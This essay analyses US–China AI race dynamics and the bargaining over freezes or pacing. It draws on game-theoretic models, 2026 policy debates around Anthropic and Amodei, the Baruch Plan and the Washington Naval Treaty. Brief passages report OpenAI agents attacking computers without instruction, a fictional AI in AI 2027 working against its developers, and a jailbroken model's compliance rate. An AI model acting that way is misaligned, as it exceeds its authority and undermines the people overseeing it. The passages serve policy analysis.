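When the leader and the laggard know each other's capability, the leader sets its safety level at the capability gap divided by e. With a gap of 0.25 and an e of 0.5, the leader chooses 50% safety, which is just low enough that the laggard gains nothing by undercutting it. A smaller gap therefore makes the leader less careful too.

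Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model, so the higher score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They found that learning a rival's capability can reduce the danger if the gap turns out to be wide, because states then compete less, but can increase it if the gap is narrow, because they cut safety to win.

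A state's beliefs about the gap can matter more than the gap itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States hurried to build its own, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), both sides learn over time. In each period, a state can use a risky version of the technology or wait until it understands the technology better. The laggard uses the risky version if it is very hostile to the leader and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of working. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can get the same performance more safely. The paper compares this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have little reason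 to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind might win by cutting a corner.

The models therefore give different results for close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller gap is always more dangerous when both teams can see each other's capability. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a moderate gap, because waiting makes the technology safer and a state that has drawn level can risk waiting. For AI, the question is whether developers would learn enough about safety from a few months' delay to justify the risk of losing.

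Experimental evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants for races of at least five rounds. Each round, players chose between a safe option that moved them one step and an unsafe one that moved them 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% took the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

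A later exploratory analysis found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The effect was statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and it depended on what the players had just done. A rival's unsafe choice in the previous round predicted a player's own unsafe choice much more reliably, so the experiment is better evidence that players copy each other's risk-taking than that falling behind causes it.

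### The sprint before a baseline

A freeze needs a baseline, meaning the date and measure that fix each party's starting position. Each party keeps whatever it gained before that date for as long as the freeze lasts, so the prospect of an agreement gives everyone a reason to speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Kydd, who showed that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in private before bargaining, to get better terms. France and China, for instance, carried out nuclear tests shortly before the test-ban treaty of 1996. Before a freeze, an AI laggard could collect as many outputs from the leader's models as possible, buy chips, hire researchers and shorten its safety tests.

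A laggard that refuses a freeze today and sprints to catch up may be sincere when it says it would accept one later. In the worked example, it turns down a freeze that gives it 20% of the benefits. Suppose that catching up would raise its share under the freeze to 30% and its chance of winning the race from 40% to 45%. The freeze would then be worth 27 points to it and racing 26.5, so it would accept.

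Diffusion makes this more plausible because it can bring a laggard close to the leader without enabling it to overtake. In Gan's calibration, the laggard's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's when the two are equally capable. Once such a laggard has nearly caught up, it has gained most of what it can from copying and would probably lose if the race continued, so that is a good time for it to freeze.

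Waiting can also widen the gap, because the leader will speed up too. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three of the 18 months. A rival that stayed a constant six months behind would trail by 0.06 on that scale at the start, but by about 0.3 in month 15. A laggard that expects such acceleration, and doubts it can shorten its lag, should want an early baseline.

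Some laggards would have little reason to hold out. In the worked example, a laggard that puts its chance of winning below about 33% accepts the 20% freeze without any payment. If its chance is only 10%, racing is worth 2 points to it and the freeze 18. Emery-Xu and colleagues see similar reasoning in the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Most states that were openly far behind gave up the race in return for peaceful nuclear technology. They included some that could have built a bomb, such as Argentina and Brazil. North Korea, which was much more hostile to its rivals, did not give up the race.

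Dependence on the leader can have the same effect. If a laggard gets 81% of its progress from diffusion and the leader suddenly halves that flow, the laggard's speed drops by about 40%. A freeze would at least stop the leader from pulling away.

China is probably not in this position today. It is only months behind and has strong researchers and a growing chip industry. But its view of a freeze could change if it came to believe export controls would keep it short of compute for years, or that American companies could stop distillation.

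## When a leader is willing to pause

A laggard would often rather freeze after it has caught up. A leader also has a reason to wait, because a longer lead gives it more time to pause later. A developer that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can stop for up to a year to make its systems safer and still be first. On this view, the leader builds up its lead now and uses it for safety work once AI becomes dangerous.

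Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument prominent in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner wrote that with a lead of a year or two, the United States could spend part of it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. With a lead of a month or two, it would have almost no time for this. Aschenbrenner also proposed that the United States offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that the United States would win and China was in no position to refuse. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for limits on its own AI.

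*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, has an ending in which the leader slows down. A fictional American company is about two months ahead of China when its staff find evidence that its best AI is working against them. A government committee votes narrowly to slow down, and the company returns to an older model that it can monitor more easily. A two-month lead is too short for this, so the government also gives the company its American rivals' compute. The gamble succeeds in the story, though Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend it as policy.

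### Building a lead, then spending it

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they tightened controls on chips, stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models and adopted AI faster. It contrasts a 2028 in which they have done this with one in which China has caught up or moved ahead. Anthropic also argues that a lead would be safer than a neck-and-neck race, in which companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports safety talks with China but thinks they would go best if the United States had a large advantage.

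Four months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed giving up some of the lead. By then, AI was doing much of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

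Amodei asks American companies to let outside evaluators work on site with roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

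Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as writing that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian regimes. If they slowed down more than that, Amodei argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the same risks less carefully, and perhaps gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. To protect the lead, Amodei wants to stop sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on unauthorised distillation, and improve security at AI companies. China would therefore be negotiating with a rival that was trying to widen its lead.

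Shultz objects that Amodei has no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Anthropic's May paper offers some evidence on their safety practices. Only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures mostly concern misuse by customers, and don't show how carefully Chinese companies would handle an AI that might escape their control.

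By slowing down, a leader can gain as much time as its lead before a rival catches up. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, Epoch AI's average, and China keeps advancing at the full American pace. If American companies drop to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead each month, and China draws level after 14 months. By then the American companies have made progress that would have taken seven months at full speed, so they have gained seven months. At a quarter speed, China draws level after about nine months, but the gain is still seven.

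Amodei hopes for a pause of a year or two. The lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's May paper would match that, but only the top of Epoch AI's range, 14 months, would cover even one year. The plan therefore seems to depend on a longer lead than the United States usually has. Diffusion eases the problem somewhat, since in Gan's calibration a six-month lead lasts 12 months after the leader stops.

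In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei asked for an American law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also backed three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and argued that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

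Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, estimates that if the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both delays would fit within a seven-month lead. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. Lifland would stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if talks failed. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who would have the leader negotiate after securing victory, Lifland would have it stop before it knows whether the laggard will.

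### What Anthropic would do alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy of pausing development if a model became too capable for its safeguards. Its rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment with narrower promises, a change Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards.

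Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead". It also promises that if every competitor near the frontier has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

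Neither promise covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company would feel the most pressure to cut corners. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The promise about a significant lead is also hard for outsiders to enforce, because Anthropic doesn't define such a lead in months and judges for itself whether it has one.

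In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*. In a passage quoted by Dawn (2026), Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the world needs. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic also warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, so a developer that secretly continued might take the lead.

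By the end of November, Anthropic had unilaterally adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Anthropic has therefore given up very little of its lead so far.

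Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic, the company calling for restraint, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed in proportion, Anthropic would stay ahead. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards safer practices when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

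### Counting the lead in chips

Parrack argues that the United States can accept pacing because its main advantage is its nine-to-one lead in compute. A few months' lead in models matters less, and China could wipe out much of it by stealing weights or research secrets. Pacing would give American companies time to improve their security. It might also slow them down very little, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

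A leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival, which Parrack thinks may make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could match the rival's research with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used 57% for research, twice the rival's total compute, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's and it could still extend its lead.

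One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies stayed separate. At nine to one, China has at most 10% of the world's compute, so by the AI Futures Project's estimates a single Chinese project could roughly match OpenAI and wouldn't be far behind Google. This objection seems serious unless the United States could pool its own compute quickly, as it does in *AI 2027*.

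Another objection is that export controls might fail. If Chinese companies tripled their compute, the compute ratio between leading American and Chinese companies would fall from 3.5 to about 1.2, and the American speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to less than 1.1. The argument that the United States could slow down without giving up too much therefore depends on keeping the controls, but China may demand an end to them in return for a freeze.

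The third is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Estimates of the gap vary widely and leave out unreleased models. A government that planned a seven-month slowdown and turned out to have only a four-month lead would finish three months behind. It could hold some time in reserve, but that would leave less time for safety work.

Even if Parrack is right that its lead allows the United States to accept pacing, that lead may make pacing hard for China to accept. Parrack notes that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to field several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. Chinese planners would presumably notice that those systems could also attack. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be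 ready to apply trade pressure.

### How the size of the lead changes the bargain

The worked example helps test whether a large enough lead makes a leader willing to stop. In it, the leader can expect 37 points from racing. Suppose its lead is small and it slows down alone. This cuts its own risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10% but lets the laggard overtake, so its chance of winning falls from 60% to 20%. It can then expect 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 13 points, 24 fewer than from racing.

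If the leader is so far ahead that it can slow down alone and still win 85% of the time, slowing down alone is worth 0.85 × 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 71.5 points to it. A joint freeze that gave it 80% of the benefits would be worth 72, only half a point more, so the leader would refuse if inspections reduced its payoff by more than that. The laggard expects 5.5 points without the freeze and 18 with it, so it is now the one that wants an agreement.

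Between these cases, a lopsided freeze can suit both sides. If the leader has a 75% chance of winning and would lose the race by slowing alone, the 80% freeze is worth 24.5 points more than racing to the leader and 5.5 points more to the laggard. A leader that wants an agreement should therefore probably negotiate while its lead is moderate, rather than follow Aschenbrenner's proposal to wait until victory is certain. But this assumes that the laggard believes it will receive its 18 points.

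### The laggard's closing window

Fearon's 1995 paper gives the commitment problem as another cause of war. A state can't rely on the promises of a rival that is growing stronger, so it may attack first, even though both would do better under a deal that the rival kept. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause such fighting even when neither side has private information.

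In AI, a leader close to a breakthrough is the rising state, even though it is already ahead. Suppose the benefits of AI are worth 5 points before the breakthrough and 95 afterwards. If the laggard sabotages the leader now, it expects a net 25 points. If it waits, it can get at most 15: the 5 available today plus the 10 it can secure later from its weakened position. The leader might promise 30, but nobody can make it hand over more than 10 after the breakthrough, so the laggard chooses sabotage.

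The laggard attacks because its position is about to worsen by 15 points and the leader can pay it only 5 beforehand. If the leader advanced more slowly, so that the laggard's position fell only from 25 to 21 before they could bargain again, a payment of 5 would be enough. Pacing can therefore reduce the danger of an attack as well as an accident, provided the laggard can see that the leader has slowed down.

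Any plan to build an overwhelming lead before talking risks convincing China that it is running out of time to act, as Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?*. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which considered whether Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became durable.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on sabotage. They argued that states would not let a rival build AI that could dominate them. A threatened state could start with spying and covert interference in training, then attack data centres with malware and finally with missiles. Each side would know this and hold back from an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's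 mutual assured destruction. They proposed making it more stable by agreeing on how disputes could escalate and building data centres far from cities.

If the threat is credible, it strengthens the laggard's bargaining position. In the example, the laggard would have to get at least 25 points from any deal, instead of the 10 it could secure after the breakthrough. A leader that ignored the threat would offer too little to reach a deal.

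Jason Ross Arnold objected, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that states may not see a breakthrough coming, since it could result from a better algorithm, with no change visible from outside the building. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to strike first, based on a guess about what the rival was building. The target might restore the model from a copy and respond with force. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), that states already deter one another without exact red lines. The threat probably doesn't need to be reliable to influence a leader,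 who has to take even a modest chance of attack seriously. But the same uncertainty makes it a dangerous basis for a long freeze.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up a much clearer lead. It was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about nine of them that summer. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would control every dangerous part of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with the bombs given up before the control system was in place.

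| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| American bombs | The United States keeps them, and can make more, until controls work | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Soviet programme | Stops, and inspectors survey Soviet uranium and enter Soviet territory | Illegal, but without international inspectors to check |
| Punishing violators | No state can use a veto | The Soviet Union keeps its veto in the Security Council |

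The United States and the Soviet Union each asked the other to take the step that was harder to reverse. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory first and rely on the United States to disarm later. Inspectors might find targets for American bombers, and the Soviet Union could not make their locations secret again. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States would still have its bombs and the knowledge to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm first and rely on the Soviet Union to stop a programme that Americans could not see.

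Neither side's actions during the talks made its promises more believable. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July. The Soviet Union, whose spies had already obtained details of the American design, started its first reactor on 25 December. Five days later the commission voted 10 to 0 for a report based on Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put the plan into effect. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared sites, which the United States considered too weak.

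A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway argued that Stalin wanted a Soviet bomb whatever the Americans did, because the American bomb had upset the balance of power. The case also weakens the prediction that large shifts in power lead to preventive attacks, since the United States did not strike the Soviet programme while it had a nuclear monopoly. It may have seen little urgency, because General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to catch up. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

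## The battleship ratios of the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States had already succeeded once with an offer to give up a lead. In November 1921, about 25 years before the Baruch Plan, it proposed that Britain, Japan and the United States stop building battleships and scrap many of those they had. Within three months they signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which also covered France and Italy and allowed Japan three-fifths of the tonnage of Britain or the United States. The treaty is probably the closest precedent for a freeze at unequal positions. It lasted almost 15 years and ended because Japan would no longer accept the smaller share.

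### What each navy was building

The treaty mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. Battleships carried the heaviest guns and the thickest armour. Battle cruisers had similar guns but less armour, which made them faster. Admirals judged a navy by its capital ships, each of which took several years to build.

In 1916 Congress approved ten battleships and six battle cruisers. By late 1921 one was finished and the other 15 were under construction, some of them 60% to 80% complete, at a cost so far of more than $330 million. Japan's "eight-eight" plan called for eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain still had the largest fleet, but many of its ships were old, and it planned four new ones in the style of the Hood, its biggest ship.

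Neither Britain nor Japan could easily pay for this. John Maurer reports in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* (The National Interest) that Japan's naval budget rose from ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. Japan's economy shrank by more than 8% that year and Britain's by 9.7%. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, wanted to keep the world's strongest navy but feared a race with the United States, which was much richer and to which Britain owed large war debts. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister, had designed the eight-eight plan, but he admitted in parliament in 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States, according to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

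The United States could afford the race, but Congress was reluctant to fund it. Senator William Borah proposed a conference to cut naval spending, and Congress backed him by a large majority. President Warren Harding wanted the six battle cruisers finished. He thought a generous public offer would satisfy voters if Britain and Japan accepted it, and that if they refused, he could blame them and ask for more ships. He told a friendly journalist that if it came to a race, the United States would "go to it". The threat may have been partly a bluff, because Congress controlled the money.

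### Hughes's opening offer

On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised the other delegates by naming the ships that each country should give up. The figures come from Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*:

| | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Ships to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 under construction (618,000 tons) | 15 (228,000 tons) | 18 |
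| Britain | 4 planned (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,000 tons) | 22 |
| Japan | 7 launched, under construction or in preparation (289,000 tons) | 10 (160,000 tons) | 10 |

Japan would also drop plans for eight ships it had not begun. The countries would build no new capital ships for ten years. After that, they could replace old ships, but The Spectator (1921) reported that no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Total tonnage could not exceed 500,000 each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan.

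The United States would give up more new tonnage than Britain and Japan combined. If all three had scrapped only their older ships and finished the new ones in the table, Japan would have had a little over half the American tonnage and Britain about 70%. Hughes was therefore offering Britain equality, and Japan a better ratio than it would have had once those ships were complete.

Hughes based the ratios on each navy's "existing strength" rather than on how large a navy each country needed, since any of them could have argued that it needed more. This is grandfathering, which means giving out rights or quotas in proportion to what each party already has. Like any such rule, it favoured whoever was ahead on the chosen date. It also left open what counted as existing strength.

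### Counting unfinished ships

Kato Tomosaburo accepted the plan in principle and added that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's. But Japan wanted a ratio of 10:7 with the United States, and Hughes had offered 10:6.

Most of the gap between these ratios came from how the two sides counted ships. By Hughes's figures, Japan's finished capital ships came to about two-thirds of the American tonnage with the Mutsu, a new battleship he had listed as unfinished, and just over 60% without it. If unfinished ships count at their full planned tonnage, Japan's share falls to about 55%, because the United States was building so many more.

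American experts counted each unfinished ship in proportion to how much of it had been built. They found that the true ratio was nearer 10:5 than 10:6, according to *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram from Hughes published by the State Department. Hughes could therefore present 10:6 as generous. He warned that raising Japan's share to meet its "national needs" would restart the race. Both governments could thus claim to be asking only for what already existed.

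The difference between 60% and 70% mattered to Japan even though, under the final American ceiling of 525,000 tons, it came to only 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships allowed. Asada explains that Japanese planners, who had obtained a confidential American war plan, believed the US Navy needed at least one and a half times Japan's strength to cross the Pacific and win. It would have 1.67 times Japan's strength at 10:6, but only 1.43 times at 10:7. By the planners' reckoning, the American fleet could therefore attack Japan successfully under the first ratio but not the second. The dispute was purely over relative gains, since no ratio could have given both navies what they wanted.

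### What bought Japan's consent

According to Asada, Kato Tomosaburo decided almost at once that Japan would have to accept 60%, but he did not tell Hughes. On 2 December he met Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record of a 1936 State Department discussion, includes a quotation from the minutes of that meeting. Kato said he still believed Japan was entitled to 70%, asked how he could justify anything less to the Japanese public, and made two suggestions.

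He first asked to keep the Mutsu. It had already steamed 500 miles and entered service a few days earlier, so scrapping it would be very unpopular at home. Hughes agreed, but only with matching concessions. Japan scrapped an older battleship, the Settsu, instead. The United States finished two of the battleships it had offered to scrap, the Colorado and the West Virginia, and gave up two older ones. Britain, which had no equally modern battleship, could build two and would then scrap four older ones.

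The swap kept the overall ratio at 10:6 by raising the ceilings to 525,000 and 315,000 tons, but it changed the balance in the most powerful ships, those with 16-inch guns. Hughes's original plan would have left the United States and Japan with one each and Britain with none. After the swap, the United States would have three, and Britain and Japan two each. Kato saved a ship that mattered to the Japanese public, but Japan lost its equality with the United States in ships with 16-inch guns.

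Kato also asked for a halt to new fortifications and naval bases on Pacific islands. A fleet loses strength as it moves away from its bases, because it needs fuel and repairs. The United States had no fortified base west of Hawaii, so its five-to-three advantage would shrink on a voyage of about 5,000 miles to the Philippines. Strong bases in the Philippines and on Guam would have restored much of that advantage. Kato wanted Hawaii included too, and offered in return not to fortify Formosa (now Taiwan) and other Japanese islands.

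Hughes first suggested that either country could fortify its islands if it gave notice, and the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement. He eventually accepted a firm halt to fortification, which became Article XIX of the treaty. It covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. Hughes insisted that Japan could have the halt only as part of a wider settlement, which included a four-power treaty that replaced Britain's alliance with Japan.

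This side payment gave Japan real security and required the United States to give up unusually little, at least as long as Congress was unwilling to fund major bases on Guam and in the Philippines. Maurer argues that Hughes agreed because he rightly believed Congress would never fund them in peacetime. In the 1936 discussion, the head of the US Navy called it absurd to talk of fortifying the Philippines after 38 years of failing to do so.

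Hughes also had help from the Cipher Bureau, a small codebreaking office run by Herbert Yardley, which read telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. The U.S. Army says that Yardley's staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages from the participating countries over a few months. In one from 28 November, which Yardley later published, Tokyo told its delegates to try for 10:6.5 if they could not get 10:7, and to fall back on 10:6 if they had to, in return for a halt to Pacific fortifications. So Hughes knew the least that Japan would accept.

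The telegrams probably strengthened Hughes's nerve more than they changed the result. The NSA, America's codebreaking agency today, describes the intelligence from the conference as of mixed importance. Hughes could also learn a good deal through ordinary diplomacy. Warren reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that Japan's foreign minister had briefed the emperor's advisers on the talks, and that the advisers understood Japan would not insist on 70%. Reading the telegrams can have gained Hughes at most the difference between 65% and 60%, which was about 26,000 tons, or less than one new battleship.

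### The final shares

The treaty text, in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists the ships that each country could keep and sets a lower or higher ceiling for the fleets that would eventually replace them:

| | Ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Later ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 |
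| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 |

Historians usually give the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, as does Nedved (2023). The last two numbers, for France and Italy, fit the ceiling of 500,000 tons in Hughes's first offer. Under the final ceiling of 525,000 tons, each country's number was 1.67.

Hughes had left France and Italy out of his opening offer because the First World War had affected their navies in unusual ways. France had spent the war fighting on land and had fallen behind at sea, so a 1921 baseline put it at a disadvantage. The French delegates asked to build ten new ships of 35,000 tons, twice what they eventually got. Hughes bypassed them and appealed to Aristide Briand, the French prime minister, who accepted the ratio for capital ships but refused it for submarines and smaller warships.

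Italy asked for a fleet as large as France's and for the lowest possible limit. It got equality with France, whose navy still had 21% more tonnage. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), by an American critic, points out that this equality was worth more than it looked, because Spain and Portugal separate France's Atlantic coast from its Mediterranean one, while Italy could keep its ships closer together. Existing strength therefore determined the shares of only the three countries whose shipbuilding Hughes most wanted to stop, and ordinary bargaining settled the rest.

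Hughes had proposed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the same 10:10:6 proportions. The final treaty capped the size and guns of individual cruisers but, because of Briand's refusal, not how many a country could build. Countries soon began competing to build them.

### The two Katos

Kato Tomosaburo's fiercest opponent was Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, his own delegation's chief naval expert, who rejected the 60% ratio and tried to send his objections to Tokyo behind his superior's back. Both men believed that the United States could outbuild Japan, but they drew opposite conclusions.

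Tomosaburo believed that Japan would lose an unlimited naval race with the United States, so it should tie the richer country to a fixed ratio. He thought that armaments were useless without the industry and trade to support them, and that avoiding war with the United States through diplomacy was the essence of national defence. On this view, Japan was better off with a navy 60% the size of America's under a treaty than with a relatively smaller one in an unlimited race.

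Kanji argued that a rich country needs fewer ships in peacetime because its factories can quickly produce more once war begins. A poor country has to win early with the ships it already has, so Japan needed a larger fleet than its wealth alone would suggest. He also considered the ratio an insult. He believed a sovereign state was entitled to equality, so asking for only 70% was already a concession.

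Which of them was right depended largely on whether the treaty would survive a crisis. As long as it held, it protected Japan from American shipyards, as Tomosaburo wanted. If it collapsed just before a war, Japan would start with the smaller fleet and then face the full output of American industry. A laggard considering a freeze faces the same problem, since the agreement may limit the leader's advantage in peacetime but give no protection once it ends.

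Tomosaburo won the argument in Washington largely through personal authority. When Japan accepted the ratio, Kanji was seen in tears, shouting that for him war with America had begun. Tomosaburo became prime minister in 1922 but died in August 1923. By then Kanji had shaped a new defence policy that named the United States as Japan's most likely enemy. Asada once thought that Tomosaburo's ideas had become orthodox in the Japanese navy, but later concluded that Kanji's were closer to its mainstream, which would mean that Japan's consent to the ratio was weaker than its signature suggested.

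### From 60% to a demand for equality

The next disputes were over the cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the treaty had left unlimited. At Geneva in 1927, the Americans wanted to extend the 10:6 ratio to these ships. Japan proposed instead to count existing strength plus the ships it had authorised, which would have given it slightly over 70%. The two countries had reversed their earlier positions. Japan now preferred to freeze existing strength because it had kept building while Congress paid for few cruisers, and the United States now preferred a fixed ratio.

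Japanese and British delegates at Geneva worked out a compromise of 65% for cruisers and destroyers, with equality in submarines. It would have given Japan 68.7% overall, but the navy ministry in Tokyo rejected it. The conference then failed because of a separate quarrel between Britain and the United States over cruisers.

Japan arrived at the London Naval Conference of 1930 with about 74% of American tonnage in these smaller ships, and over 80% in heavy cruisers. It asked for 70% in both categories and 78,000 tons of submarines. The compromise of 13 March gave it 69.75% overall and equality in submarines, at 52,700 tons each. Its formal limit in heavy cruisers was only 60%, but the United States promised to delay building three of its own, which kept Japan slightly above 70% until the treaty expired in 1936.

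The deal left Japan only a quarter of a percentage point short of its overall target, yet it caused far more anger in Tokyo than that gap would suggest. Kanji, by then the navy's chief of staff, wrote that the real issue was no longer naval power but national prestige. The heavy cruisers also mattered militarily, because Japan planned to use them to wear down an American fleet on its way across the Pacific. The United States promised to delay three of its own heavy cruisers, but this gave Japan a better ratio for only a few years, after which it would face the 60% it had tried to avoid.

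Opponents of the ratios gained control of the Japanese navy over the next few years. In early 1934 the foreign minister, Hirota Koki, told parliament that he doubted whether limiting navies by ratio was rational, according to *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*. That March, Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to its treaty limits. Until then the actual gap between the two navies had been smaller than the legal one, because the United States had not used its full share.

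In talks in London in autumn 1934, Japan insisted on the same upper limit for every major navy, although 13 years earlier it had said it never wanted an equal navy. Britain and the United States refused, and on 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the treaty.

An equal ratio in the treaty would not have made Japan as rich as the United States. In 1940, when no treaty limited its fleet, Congress approved a 70% expansion of the American navy, which bore out Tomosaburo's warning about an unlimited race.

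### Who gave up more

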